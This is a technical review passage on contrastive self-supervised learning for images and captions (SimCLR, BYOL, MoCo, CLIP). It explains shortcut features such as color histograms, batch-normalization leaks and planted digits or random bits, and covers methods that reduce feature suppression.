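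The viewmaker's advantage was larger where people had spent less time designing augmentations. It improved accuracy by about 9 points on average across a set of speech tasks, and by up to 17 points in recognizing activities from wearable sensors. It did worse at identifying speakers in LibriSpeech, the collection used for pretraining, where accuracy was 88.3% with viewmaker views and 97.1% with the best hand-designed views. On speakers from another collection, VoxCeleb1, the viewmaker was ahead, 12.1% to 7.8%. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that background noise or microphone type made LibriSpeech speakers easier to identify, and that the viewmaker had removed these cues. If so, the encoder with the lower score could have learned more about voices, but they did not test this directly.

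With photographs, the benefit of a viewmaker depended on which augmentations were already in use. Random cropping and flipping alone gave 73.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding a viewmaker raised this to 83.1%. Adding one to SimCLR's full set of augmentations did not improve accuracy on clean images.

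## Color histograms and the crop-and-color recipe, 2019 to 2020

Neither the lens nor the viewmaker improved on SimCLR when SimCLR used all of its own augmentations. Chen and colleagues had tested augmentations one at a time and in pairs, and random cropping with color distortion did far better than any other pair. They conjectured that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colors, so without color distortion a network can match them by color alone. The evidence for this is good but mostly indirect. Around the same time, researchers found a second shortcut in contrastive learning, which came from the network's calculations rather than the photographs.

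### How SimCLR trains an encoder

SimCLR works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of photographs, 4,096 by default, and makes two views of each by random cropping and resizing, mirroring, color distortion and blurring.
2. The encoder, a ResNet-50, turns each view into a vector h of 2,048 numbers.
3. A small network called the projection head turns h into a vector z of 128 numbers.
4. The program compares the z vectors of all views in the batch, computes the loss and updates both networks.
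5. After training, researchers discard the projection head and use h as the representation.

The loss is a form of InfoNCE, the usual loss for contrastive learning. For a view i whose partner is p, it is

L(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, p)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ].

Here s(i, k) is the cosine similarity of two z vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The sum runs over all the other views in the batch, including the partner. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the right partner, so the loss is the cross-entropy for picking the partner out of 8,191 candidates.

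The temperature τ controls how much weight the most similar candidates get. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and the only two negatives have similarities of 0.7 and 0.1. At τ = 0.5, the partner gets a probability of 53%, and the closer negative gets 77% of the rest. At τ = 0.1, the partner gets 88%, and the closer negative gets almost all of the rest. A low temperature therefore makes training concentrate on the negatives hardest to tell from the partner.

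As with jigsaw puzzles, accuracy on the pretext task is a poor guide to the quality of the encoder. At a temperature of 0.05, Chen and colleagues' network found the right partner 90.5% of the time and reached 59.7% accuracy in linear evaluation on ImageNet. At 0.1, it found the right partner less often (87.8%) but reached 64.4% in linear evaluation. Replacing cosine similarity with a measure that also depends on the length of the vectors gave the highest pretext accuracy of any version, about 92%, and the lowest linear accuracy, about 57%.

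The projection head protects some of the information in h, the representation that researchers use, from the loss. The loss is computed on the head's output, z. Training pushes z to stay the same when a view is augmented, so z tends to lose whatever the augmentations alter. Linear evaluation was more than 10 points better on h than on z. To see what z had lost, Chen and colleagues added random rotation to the augmentations and then trained classifiers to identify a view's rotation. The classifiers were right 67.6% of the time from h but only 25.6% from z, where guessing gives 25%.

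### Matching crops by color

A color histogram records the share of an image's pixels that have each color, but not where those pixels are. The table shows invented three-color histograms for two crops from each of three photographs.

| Photograph | First crop: blue, green, brown (%) | Second crop: blue, green, brown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 60, 5, 35 | 50, 10, 40 |
| Forest | 10, 70, 20 | 5, 65, 30 |
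| Dog on a lawn | 5, 40, 55 | 10, 35, 55 |

One way to compare two histograms is to add up the smaller of their two shares for each color. The first beach crop overlaps with the second by 50 + 5 + 35 = 90%, but with the second forest crop by only 40% and the second dog crop by 50%. The first forest and dog crops also overlap most with their own partners, by 90% and 95%. A network that only compared histograms would match all three pairs, even if one dog crop showed the head and the other the tail.

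Now suppose the program shifts the hues of the second crops. The second forest crop becomes 65% blue, 30% green and 5% brown, and the second beach crop becomes 40% blue, 50% green and 10% brown. The first beach crop now overlaps 70% with the second forest crop and only 55% with the second beach crop, so comparing histograms produces the wrong match.

With 8,191 candidates instead of three, color would have to supply somewhat more than 13 bits, which is plausible. Six independent color measurements with eight distinguishable levels each would carry 18 bits, and a histogram can have hundreds of entries. But those entries are correlated, and two crops of one photograph can differ in color. For example, one crop of a beach might show only sky and the other only sand.

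Chen and colleagues illustrated the idea by plotting the distribution of pixel brightness in several crops of two photographs. Crops of the same photograph had similar distributions, and crops of different photographs had different ones, until the program distorted the colors.

### Augmentations alone and in pairs

ImageNet photographs vary in size, so the program has to crop and resize them, which makes it hard to test an augmentation without cropping. Chen and colleagues therefore cropped each photograph once, used the same crop for both views, and applied the augmentation they were testing to only one view. This lowers accuracy overall but allows a comparison between augmentations. The figures are linear evaluation accuracies on ImageNet.

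| Augmentation | Alone (%) | After random cropping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 33.1 | – |
| Cutout (blanking a random rectangle) | 25.6 | 33.9 |
| Color distortion | 18.8 | 56.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 9.8 | 39.9 |
| Sobel filter | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| Rotation | 2.6 | 30.2 |

Cropping, the best single augmentation, gave only 33.1% accuracy, although the model matched views almost perfectly. Adding color distortion after cropping raised accuracy by 23.2 points, to 56.3%. The order made little difference, as distorting the colors before cropping gave 55.8%.

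Color distortion alone did badly, probably because both views showed the same crop. Every outline stayed in the same place, so the network could match the views by their layout. Cropping removes this shortcut by changing the layout, but it leaves most of the colors, which the network can match instead unless color distortion is also applied.

The Sobel filter, which replaces color with outlines, was the second-best addition to cropping. It was almost useless alone, but adding it to cropping raised accuracy by 12.9 points. When only one view is filtered, the network has to match an outline drawing to a color photograph, so comparing colors doesn't help. Cropping therefore benefited most from the two augmentations that disrupt color most, as the histogram explanation predicts. Without cropping, those two together gave only about 21% accuracy, presumably because both leave the layout intact.

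Disrupting the histogram is probably not the only way a second augmentation helps. Adding noise to cropping raised accuracy by 6.8 points, although noise leaves the overall color of a photograph mostly unchanged. Cutout reached 40.0% accuracy with the Sobel filter, compared with 33.9% with color distortion.

Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the color distortion, this time with SimCLR's usual augmentations on both views. They trained a supervised classifier with the same augmentations.

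| Augmentation | SimCLR (%) | Trained with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Color distortion at 1/8 strength | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| Color distortion at 1/4 strength | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| Color distortion at 1/2 strength | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Color distortion at full strength | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Full strength with blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| AutoAugment | 61.1 | 77.1 |

Stronger color distortion raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% but lowered the accuracy of the classifier trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Short training may explain part of the drop, since Chen and colleagues note that longer training improves results with stronger augmentation by about half a point. AutoAugment, a set of augmentations that other researchers had selected by testing them on labeled data, worked best for training with labels, but it worked less well for SimCLR than simple color distortion at half strength.

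This difference is evidence that color distortion does more than make the training images more varied, since added variety should also help a classifier trained with labels. Such a classifier can't do well by matching colors, because photographs of one category come in many colors. Distortion therefore removes no comparable shortcut and mainly deprives the classifier of information.

### How far the evidence goes

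Later descriptions often leave out that the histogram explanation was a conjecture. Google Research's *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR*, a plain-language account of the work, says that combining augmentations is important to prevent trivial agreement between color histograms. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, write that a network given only random crops can mostly solve the task with histograms. Plots of two photographs can't show how often histograms would identify the matching crop among thousands of candidates. A direct test would match the crops in a full batch by their histograms alone and count the correct matches. Another test would measure how well an encoder trained without color distortion can reproduce the histogram of a new photograph.

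The lens, an adversary trained to make matching harder, provides some independent support. Minderer and colleagues found that with SimCLR it mainly reduced color saturation and blurred fine detail, although its training did not specify either change. These changes resemble two of SimCLR's own augmentations, color jitter and blur. When Minderer and colleagues removed those augmentations, the lens improved the encoder, but not beyond the accuracy of ordinary SimCLR. The lens had also altered color across the whole image in exemplar matching, a closely related task.

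The encoder probably learns more than color, even when random crops are the only augmentation. In Grill and colleagues' experiments, SimCLR trained this way still reached 40.3% on ImageNet, and it is hard to see how color histograms could separate 1,000 categories that well. Color more likely makes many pairs easy to match, which reduces but does not remove the pressure to learn other features.

*An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, which doesn't mention shortcuts. It argues that augmentations help when they make different photographs of the same category look more alike. For example, two brown dogs of slightly different shades can produce nearly identical views after random changes in brightness. In a simplified model, the program multiplies each color channel of an image by a random factor. If every crop shows only one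 kind of thing, adding this change to cropping halves the smallest distance between views of different photographs in a category. The effect is weaker if the crops show a mixture, such as a dog and a sofa. The paper gives this as part of the reason color distortion did so badly without cropping.

Both explanations could be true, since a color change that makes two dogs look alike also makes the histogram less reliable. The results for training with labels are harder to explain with the theory alone, because making photographs of one category look more alike should help there too.

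### A leak through batch normalization

The second shortcut came from batch normalization, a standard part of networks such as ResNet-50. It rescales each internal value x to

(x − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over a group of examples. The output for one photograph therefore depends slightly on which other photographs are in its group. In contrastive learning, this dependence can reveal which views belong together.

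Large training runs spread each batch over many processors, and each processor usually calculates the normalization statistics μ and σ from its own share. In SimCLR, the two views of a photograph go to the same processor, so they share the same μ and σ. If the effect of these statistics is detectable in the outputs, the network can ignore every candidate from the other processors. With 4,096 photographs on 128 processors, each processor handles 64 views, so this shortcut would cut the candidates from 8,191 to 63. That would supply about 7 of the 13 bits needed to identify the matching view, regardless of what the photographs showed.

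No augmentation can remove this cue, because it isn't in the photographs. Researchers instead changed the normalization or the grouping:

- SimCLR computes μ and σ over all processors together, so every view in the batch has the same values and they no longer distinguish anything.
- MoCo, a contrastive method from *Momentum Contrast*, changes which photographs share a processor.
- Later versions of contrastive predictive coding use other kinds of normalization that don't mix examples in this way.

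*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) gives the clearest account of the problem. MoCo uses one encoder for the view to be matched and another for the candidates. With ordinary batch normalization, the network quickly reached a low loss but did not learn good representations. MoCo takes its negatives from earlier batches, so the correct match was the only candidate processed in the same batch as the view being matched. This may have made the information leaked through batch normalization especially useful.

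MoCo's repair is to shuffle the batch before distributing it to the second encoder's processors, then restore the order of the outputs. The two views of a photograph are therefore normalized with different groups of examples. According to the paper, this solved the problem. The result is stronger evidence about the cause than most repairs provide, because shuffling changes only which examples share a group and leaves the photographs, augmentations and type of normalization the same. The network must have been using the grouping in some way, although the paper describes a leak only as a possible explanation.

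In contrastive predictive coding, the network has to predict the vectors of some parts of an input from other parts. For photographs, it encodes each patch separately so that information from the patches it has to predict doesn't reach the others. Batch normalization can leak this information because it calculates the mean and standard deviation over all the patches. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) found that batch normalization made large models worse at downstream tasks and suggested this leak as the reason. The paper replaced it with layer normalization, which uses only the values within a single example. This raised accuracy by 2 points, but it also made training more efficient, so the gain doesn't measure how much the leak had reduced accuracy.

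The same problem appears in speech, where the network predicts later parts of a recording from earlier ones. *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) reports that batch normalization leaked information between the earlier and later parts, which made the task trivial and training unstable. Normalizing over channels, without sharing statistics across the recording, fixed this.

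*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) explains that any calculation that mixes examples can reveal the answer, because each example is both an input and part of the answer for others. It also lists another fix for methods with two encoders: the encoder that doesn't receive gradients can normalize with running averages from many earlier batches instead of the current group's mean and standard deviation.

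A fix that works for one kind of network may fail for another. *GraphMoco* (2023) applied MoCo to functions in compiled programs, which it represents as graphs. A graph network first joins all graphs in a batch into one large graph, and MoCo's shuffling did not stop the network from using the leak. Shuffling the graphs earlier, during batch assembly, fixed the problem.

### Training without negatives

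Grill and colleagues argued that a method without negatives would depend less on color distortion. Their method, BYOL, uses two networks with the same architecture. The online network sees one view and has to predict the output of the target network for the other view. Only the online network learns from the loss, which is

L = 2 − 2 cos(q(z), z′),

where z and z′ are the outputs of the online and target networks and q is a small additional network called the predictor. After each step, the target's weights ξ move slightly toward the online weights θ:

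ξ ← mξ + (1 − m)θ.

With m = 0.99, each update moves the target network's weights 1% of the way toward the online network's weights. As in SimSiam, a constant output would minimize the loss, but Grill and colleagues did not observe this collapse when they kept both the predictor and the slowly changing target.

They then removed augmentations from BYOL and their own version of SimCLR. The figures are linear evaluation accuracies on ImageNet after 300 passes through the data, averaged over three runs. The middle row is calculated from the drops they report.

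| Augmentations | BYOL (%) | SimCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.5 | 67.9 |
| All except color distortion | 63.4 | 45.7 |
| Random crops only | 59.4 | 40.3 |

Removing color distortion cost BYOL 9.1 points and SimCLR 22.2. With random crops alone, BYOL lost 18% of its original accuracy and SimCLR 41%.

Grill and colleagues attribute the difference to the two losses. A SimCLR encoder that represents the color histogram well can already tell most photographs apart, so representing shape would lower its loss only slightly. In BYOL, the online network has to predict the target's entire output. If that output contains any information about shape, an online network that represents only color cannot predict all of it, and its loss stays higher than it could be.

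A related argument about variance supports this. If the predictor is as good as it can be, the expected squared error that remains is

E[Σᵢ Var(z′ᵢ | z)],

which is the part of the target's output that z doesn't determine. Removing information from z can't make this smaller, so the online network never lowers its error by discarding a feature. Grill and colleagues made this argument about a simplified version of BYOL, to explain why it doesn't collapse, and they present it as a hypothesis.

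The explanation requires the target to contain some information about shape. One experiment suggests that even an untrained network supplies enough to start with. The output of a network with random weights gave 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, but a second network trained to predict that output reached 18.8%. BYOL repeats this process with a target that keeps improving.

BYOL differs from SimCLR in its predictor and target network as well as its lack of negatives, so comparing the two doesn't show that negatives cause the difference in results. BYOL is still affected, with a substantial loss of 9.1 points. Planting random bits in the images is a stricter test of whether BYOL keeps other features when an easy one is available.

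Addepalli, Bhogale and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations*, reduced BYOL's dependence on color changes further by training the network to predict rotations as well as match views. The total loss is

L = L(BYOL) + λ L(rotation),

where λ sets the weight of the rotation task. Turning an image doesn't change its color histogram, so the histogram is useless for predicting the rotation.

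They trained on CIFAR-10 with and without color jitter, the random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

| Training | With color jitter (%) | Without color jitter (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 89.30 | 85.90 | 3.40 |
| BYOL with rotation prediction | 91.89 | 91.28 | 0.61 |

Removing color jitter lowered performance by only 0.61 points with rotation prediction, compared with 3.40 points for BYOL alone. The combined method performed better without jitter than BYOL alone did with it. *Multi-Modal Deep Clustering* had also found that rotation prediction made removing color unnecessary.

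Addepalli and colleagues instead attribute most of the overall improvement to the cleaner training signal from rotation labels, which are always correct. Two random crops of one photograph may show unrelated things, such as a dog and the wall behind it, but BYOL still trains the network to give them similar outputs. When the researchers deliberately made some rotation labels wrong, the benefit shrank. This could explain why rotation prediction helps BYOL in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why the network then needs color jitter less.

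The effect of rotation depends on how the network is trained to use it. When Addepalli and colleagues rotated the views without training BYOL to predict the angle, it learned to ignore rotation and accuracy fell from 89.30% to 79.70%. Jigsaw puzzles also worked as an additional task. On a 100-category part of ImageNet, puzzles alone gave 42.01% accuracy and BYOL alone gave 71.02%, but together they gave 73.60%, the same as BYOL with rotation prediction. Combining BYOL with both tasks gave 74.72%.

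Addepalli and colleagues suggest that being able to omit color jitter would be most useful for distinguishing similar categories, where color is often one of the few visible differences. SimCLR's recipe trains the encoder to ignore differences in color.

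## Experiments with planted features, 2020 to 2024

Nobody knows how many bits color contributes to SimCLR's matching task, so removing color distortion can't show how strong a shortcut has to be before it displaces other features. Researchers therefore planted a feature of known strength in the images and tested whether the encoder still learned what they already showed. Minderer and colleagues had planted arrows and color shifts, but these were either present or absent. Chen, Luo and Li varied the strength of their planted features step by step, and Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, extended the method to photographs with captions. In both studies, contrastive encoders trained with a strong planted feature failed to learn much of what was still visible in the images. The planted features were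 easier to use than most natural ones, so the results are closer to a worst case than to an estimate for ordinary photographs.

The planted feature must appear in both views, or the network can't use it for matching. It must also leave the original image legible, so that lost information can't explain a failure to learn the original feature. After training, researchers use linear evaluation to test for the original feature and, where possible, for the planted one.

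### Digits laid over photographs

Chen, Luo and Li placed copies of a handwritten MNIST digit in nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph, presumably so that most crops would contain a copy. They added the digits before SimCLR's usual cropping and color distortion, so the digits went through the same augmentations as the photographs.

They controlled the strength of the cue by changing how many different MNIST images they used, from one to all 60,000. With only one, every photograph has the same digit, so the digit is useless for matching. In a batch of 1,024 photographs, each photograph shares its MNIST image with about 128 others if eight images are used, and with two others on average if 512 are used. With all 60,000, a photograph almost always has an MNIST image that no other photograph in the batch has.

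As the number of MNIST images grew, the encoder's features became better for recognizing digits and much worse for recognizing ImageNet objects. This happened at all three temperatures tested, and changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. A ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels on the same images had about the same accuracy regardless of how many MNIST images were used, so the digits were not hiding the objects.

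The digits in this control were unrelated to the ImageNet categories, so using them would not have helped a network trained with labels classify the images. The control therefore doesn't show that training with labels prevents feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li note that suppression may also occur in supervised learning.

The improvement in digit recognition is weaker evidence of competition than the decline in object recognition. The digit test used all of MNIST, and an encoder trained on only eight handwritten images would probably do badly on it even if no other features competed with the digits. Without competition, greater variety in the digits can't explain why the encoder got worse at recognizing objects.

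### A large digit and a small one

The planted feature doesn't have to be an artifact. In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li placed two MNIST digits on a blank canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit was always 20 by 20 pixels, and the other ranged from that size to 80 by 80. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images with random cropping and resizing, then tested it on canvases with a single digit. The table gives accuracy on the small digit.

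| Size of the other digit (pixels) | Trained with labels (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 |
| 70 | 99.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 |

At a temperature of 0.2, accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. Most of the drop came when the large digit grew from 50 to 60 pixels. Accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99%.

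An 80-pixel digit covers about half the canvas and will often overlap the small one. But the network trained with labels still recognized the small digit 99.0% of the time, so overlap can't be the main cause. Having several objects in an image doesn't cause the problem by itself either. When Chen, Luo and Li used digits of equal size, SimCLR's accuracy stayed at about 98% to 99% with up to eight digits on the canvas.

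Cropping probably contributes, because a random crop is more likely to miss a small digit than a large one, which makes the small digit a less reliable cue. But the encoder learned the small digit well when the other digit was equally small, so cropping did not prevent it from learning small digits when no easier cue was available.

Lowering the temperature to 0.05 helped considerably but did not solve the problem. A low temperature gives more weight to the most similar negatives, which are probably canvases whose large digits look alike. The small digit can help tell those apart.

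Of the three experiments, this one uses images most like ordinary photographs, in which a large object often appears with smaller ones. Someone using a contrastive encoder to find small objects might have the same problem even if the data contain no lens fringes or watermarks.

### Random bits

The third experiment gives the most control over the amount of planted information. Chen, Luo and Li drew a random integer for each image, wrote it in binary, and added each bit as an extra channel alongside red, green and blue. Every pixel in an extra channel had the same value, so cropping didn't change the bit, and they applied SimCLR's augmentations only to the color channels. Both views of an image therefore had the same bits.

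Accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell quickly after the researchers added a few bits. According to their project page, the network learns the added bits quickly and then stops improving.

None of the changes they tried to the contrastive method prevented this. They tried loss functions that spread the encoder's outputs differently, several batch and network sizes, and MoCo's store of negatives from earlier batches. Lowering the temperature helped slightly but reduced accuracy when no bits were added.

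Chen, Luo and Li report that BYOL, which uses no negatives, also suffered from suppression in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. This weakens Grill and colleagues' argument that an easy feature shouldn't stop BYOL from learning others. The argument may hold for color histograms, but BYOL evidently has no general protection against suppression.

The paper doesn't clearly explain how the integers were sampled. It gives the range as 1 to log₂(n) and the number of binary channels as n. Taken literally, that range would contain only four integers when n = 16, or two bits of information, yet the paper describes the added feature as carrying n bits. The n-bit description makes sense if the program actually chose from 2ⁿ integers.

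The number of bits added can overestimate how much information the integers provide for telling images apart. The overestimate matters little at 15 bits, roughly the number that disabled learning on CIFAR-10, but a lot at 30. If the program draws uniformly from 2¹⁵ integers, some images draw the same one, and the integers provide about 14.5 bits of this information. They can provide at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, however many channels the program adds, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

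### What ten shared bits do to the loss

A batch of 1,024 images shows why so few bits are enough. The program makes 2,048 views, so each view has 2,047 candidates for its partner. A network that guesses blindly has a loss of

ln 2,047 ≈ 7.6,

using natural logarithms, as contrastive losses usually do.

Now suppose that each image has a random code of 10 bits. There are 1,024 possible codes, so the average number of other images with the same code as a given image is

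1,023/1,024 ≈ 1.

That other image contributes two views. A network that reads only the code can therefore narrow 2,047 candidates down to about three, the right partner and two wrong views, and its loss falls to about

ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

The code alone has removed about 86% of the loss. Everything else in the images, including every object, can lower it only by the remaining 1.1. (Some images share their code with nobody and others with several images. Averaging over these cases gives a slightly lower loss of about 0.9.)

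The calculation assumes that the network can completely rule out candidates with the wrong code. In SimCLR, how close it can come to this depends on the temperature, τ. Suppose two views have a cosine similarity of 1 if they share a code and 0 otherwise, which is about the best an encoder can do with thousands of vectors. Each candidate with the right code then gets exp(1/τ) times as much weight as one with the wrong code.

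At τ = 0.05 this factor is about 485 million, so the wrong codes barely affect the loss, which is still about 1.1. At τ = 0.2 it is only 148, and the 2,044 candidates with wrong codes still have most of the weight. A network that used only the code would then have a loss of 2.82, and one that also picked out the right partner among the matching codes would have a loss of 2.69. Learning the rest of the image would therefore lower the loss by only 0.13, compared with 1.1 at τ = 0.05. This could be one reason that a lower temperature reduced suppression in the experiments.

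Each added bit halves the number of images in a batch that share a code. The batch therefore has to double to keep one such image for every view and give the encoder the same reason to learn something besides the code. Eleven bits would require 2,048 images, and 20 bits about a million. The batch sizes tested on MNIST ranged from 128 to 1,024, a factor of eight, which should make up for only three bits, so it is not surprising that larger batches did not stop the encoder from relying on the code.

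Chen, Luo and Li also tested this limit using only the part of the contrastive loss that pushes the outputs for different images apart, without the part that pulls views of the same image together. They trained a network on images that contained only random bits. The loss stopped falling once the images had more than a few bits, and raising that threshold by a fixed number of bits required multiplying the batch size.

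### Why a variational autoencoder keeps the digit

Random bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing images instead of matching them. Chen, Luo and Li trained one of the same size on MNIST with the same added bits, and its features remained almost as good for recognizing digits.

The difference comes from the two losses. Once a contrastive network can tell the images in a batch apart, its loss can't fall much further. An autoencoder that stores only the random bits can't reconstruct the digit, so its loss stays high until it also learns the shape. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) uses this principle to counter suppression by training an encoder on both a contrastive task and a predictive task that requires it to retain information about the input.

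The result doesn't show that autoencoders learn better features in general. On MNIST, the shape an autoencoder has to reconstruct also identifies the digit. With a photograph, it has to reconstruct grass and sky too, and may use much of its vector for details unrelated to the object.

### Identifiers in photographs and captions

Bleeker and colleagues planted features in the data of models that match photographs to captions. These models have one encoder for images and another for text, and contrastive training gives a photograph and its caption similar vectors. Augmentation is harder to use as a defense here because images and text are different kinds of input and people write the captions.

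Each identifier is a six-digit number. The program places it across the top of the photograph as six MNIST digits and adds it to the end of the caption with spaces between the digits. It does this after augmentation, so augmentation can't remove the identifier. It also picks a new handwritten example of each digit every time, so the image encoder has to learn to read the digits rather than memorize their pixels.

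They tested two models, CLIP and VSE++, on two datasets with five captions per photograph. Flickr30k has 31,000 photographs, and MS-COCO has about 123,000. They took OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, and trained it further for five passes through each dataset. They trained VSE++, a smaller model, from scratch for 30 passes.

The score is the sum of the percentages of searches in which a model ranks a correct match among its first one, five and ten results. It covers searches from image to text and from text to image, so the maximum is 600. The next table shows scores on test data without identifiers. LTD and IFM are remedies added to the training with identifiers.

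| Model and dataset | Trained without identifiers | Trained with identifiers | With LTD | With IFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

After training with a unique identifier for each photograph, both models matched test photographs and captions perfectly as long as the test data had identifiers too. When it had none, VSE++ did no better than chance, so it had apparently learned nothing useful about the photographs or the captions. Guessing would score about 3.2 on the 1,000 test photographs usually used for Flickr30k and about 0.6 on the 5,000 for MS-COCO.

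CLIP did worse after the extra training because training on easier data partly destroyed the good features it already had for matching photographs and captions. The damage was much greater on MS-COCO, perhaps because that dataset is about four times as large, so five passes gave CLIP about four times as many updates.

Bleeker and colleagues ran a control to check whether the digits lowered scores by confusing the encoders or covering something important. When they added identifiers only to the photographs or only to the captions, CLIP's scores did not drop, and VSE++'s dropped slightly only when the identifiers were in the captions. The digits lowered scores severely only when the model could use them for matching. They also limited the number of different identifiers, much as in the random-bit experiment, and scores on clean test data fell as the number of bits grew.

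### Two partial remedies

Latent target decoding (LTD) adds a task that the identifier alone can't solve. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns the caption into a vector, and the caption encoder's output must contain enough information to reproduce that vector. For VSE++, this recovered about two-thirds of the lost score on Flickr30k but only a fifth on MS-COCO. As in the autoencoder result, the loss rewards the encoder for keeping what is in the input, but LTD depends on a language model that has already learned which parts of a sentence matter.

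Implicit feature modification (IFM), from Robinson and colleagues, makes the matching task harder. The version used here subtracts a small amount ε from the similarity of the right pair and adds ε to the similarities of all wrong pairs before computing an additional loss. IFM did better than LTD for CLIP, recovering about half of the lost score on Flickr30k and a quarter on MS-COCO, measured against its own control runs. It did not help VSE++. This may be because CLIP, unlike VSE++, already had other features to use when the task became harder.

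Bleeker and colleagues conclude that contrastive losses are not sufficient for learning everything that photographs and captions share. They also argue on theoretical grounds that contrastive training will discard details found in only one of an image's captions. For example, if one caption mentions a red car and another mentions a car on a street, an image encoder trained to match the first needs the color but not the street.

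The experiments don't test this argument directly, because all five captions of a photograph have the same identifier. Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much caption-specific information the models keep. VSE++ also lost information that all five captions shared, such as the car itself, and the argument about differing captions doesn't predict that loss. The theory also assumes that the encoder keeps only the information needed for matching, but the loss function doesn't require it to discard the rest.

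### How far planted features resemble natural ones

Random bits and caption identifiers, like the arrows that Minderer and colleagues planted, are more reliable than most natural cues because they match exactly and augmentation never changes them. By contrast, a watermark that appears in 1% of photographs can help the network with only about 1% of its matches.

Unlike color, planted features also contain no information about the original image. A mostly green photograph is more likely to show a cow than a ship, so an encoder that learns only color will still be somewhat useful for recognizing objects, while one that learns only a random number will not. SimCLR trained with random crops alone still learned a good deal about objects, although color was available as a shortcut, whereas random bits harmed learning far more.

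The digits over ImageNet photographs are a more realistic test because they went through cropping and color distortion. The two-digit canvas is even more realistic. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic, because competing features are very hard to control in large collections of natural images.

*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) looked for feature suppression in images with planted features and in natural images. With MNIST digits planted on CIFAR photographs, SimCLR and a later version of MoCo both learned the digits well and the photographs less well, and the imbalance was larger for SimCLR. For natural images, the paper reports that CLIP gave strikingly similar vectors to pictures of objects facing in very different directions, which it interprets as severe feature suppression.

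The CLIP result has another possible explanation. Captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing, so CLIP might not have learned this even if no easier feature had been available. A planted feature avoids this ambiguity because the researcher can remove it and train again. For similar evidence from natural data, researchers could compare captions that mention direction with and without other details that identify the photograph, and test whether the encoder learns direction only when those details are missing.

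## Why contrastive losses permit feature suppression, and methods against it, since 2021

The experiments with planted features show that suppression happens, but not whether the loss or the training causes it. Robinson and colleagues proved that, under idealized assumptions, an encoder can ignore a feature completely and still reach the minimum loss, so better optimization does not guarantee that all features are represented. Later researchers studied which of these minimum-loss encoders training tends to find, and several groups changed the loss or the training procedure to keep more features. These changes can recover a suppressed feature almost completely in images made to show the problem, but they have added little on ordinary photographs when training uses SimCLR's full set of augmentations.

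### Equal losses, different features

Robinson and colleagues' model builds each image from several features, such as color, shape and texture. The features take their values independently, and different combinations of values always give different images. The encoder maps each image to a vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere.

Under the strict definition of feature suppression, an encoder suppresses a feature when its output is statistically independent of that feature, so no classifier could recover the feature from the output. If the encoder distinguishes the feature, some classifier can recover it, though not necessarily a linear one.

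With an unlimited number of negatives, and leaving out a constant, the InfoNCE loss becomes

L = (1/2τ) E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + E log E exp(f(x⁺)·f(x⁻)/τ),

where x and x⁺ are two views of one image and x⁻ is a view of another. The first term is zero when both views of every image get the same output. The second is smallest when the outputs spread evenly over the whole sphere.

If each feature is a point drawn evenly from a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output, an encoder that outputs only the color has the lowest possible loss. Its outputs agree across views because augmentation doesn't change the underlying color, and they spread evenly because the colors do. An encoder that outputs only the shape has the same loss. Since the first encoder suppresses shape and the second distinguishes it, this proves Robinson and colleagues' first proposition, that for any feature, some encoders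 that minimize the loss suppress it and others distinguish it.

The assumption about the sphere is strong because it requires every feature alone to be rich enough to distinguish any number of images. Random bits or caption identifiers come close if there are enough of them, but many natural features don't. In Trifeature, the test set with ten colors, ten shapes and ten textures, an encoder that output only color could produce only ten different vectors, so its loss would be above the minimum.

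The size of this gap depends on the temperature. Suppose a batch has 512 images, so each view has 1,023 candidates and shares its color with about 102 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that two outputs have a cosine similarity of 1 if the encoder treats the images as the same and 0 otherwise. The losses are then as follows.

| What the encoder separates | Loss at temperature 0.5 | Loss at temperature 0.05 |
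|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Colors only | 5.43 | 4.63 |
| Every image | 4.94 | about 0 |

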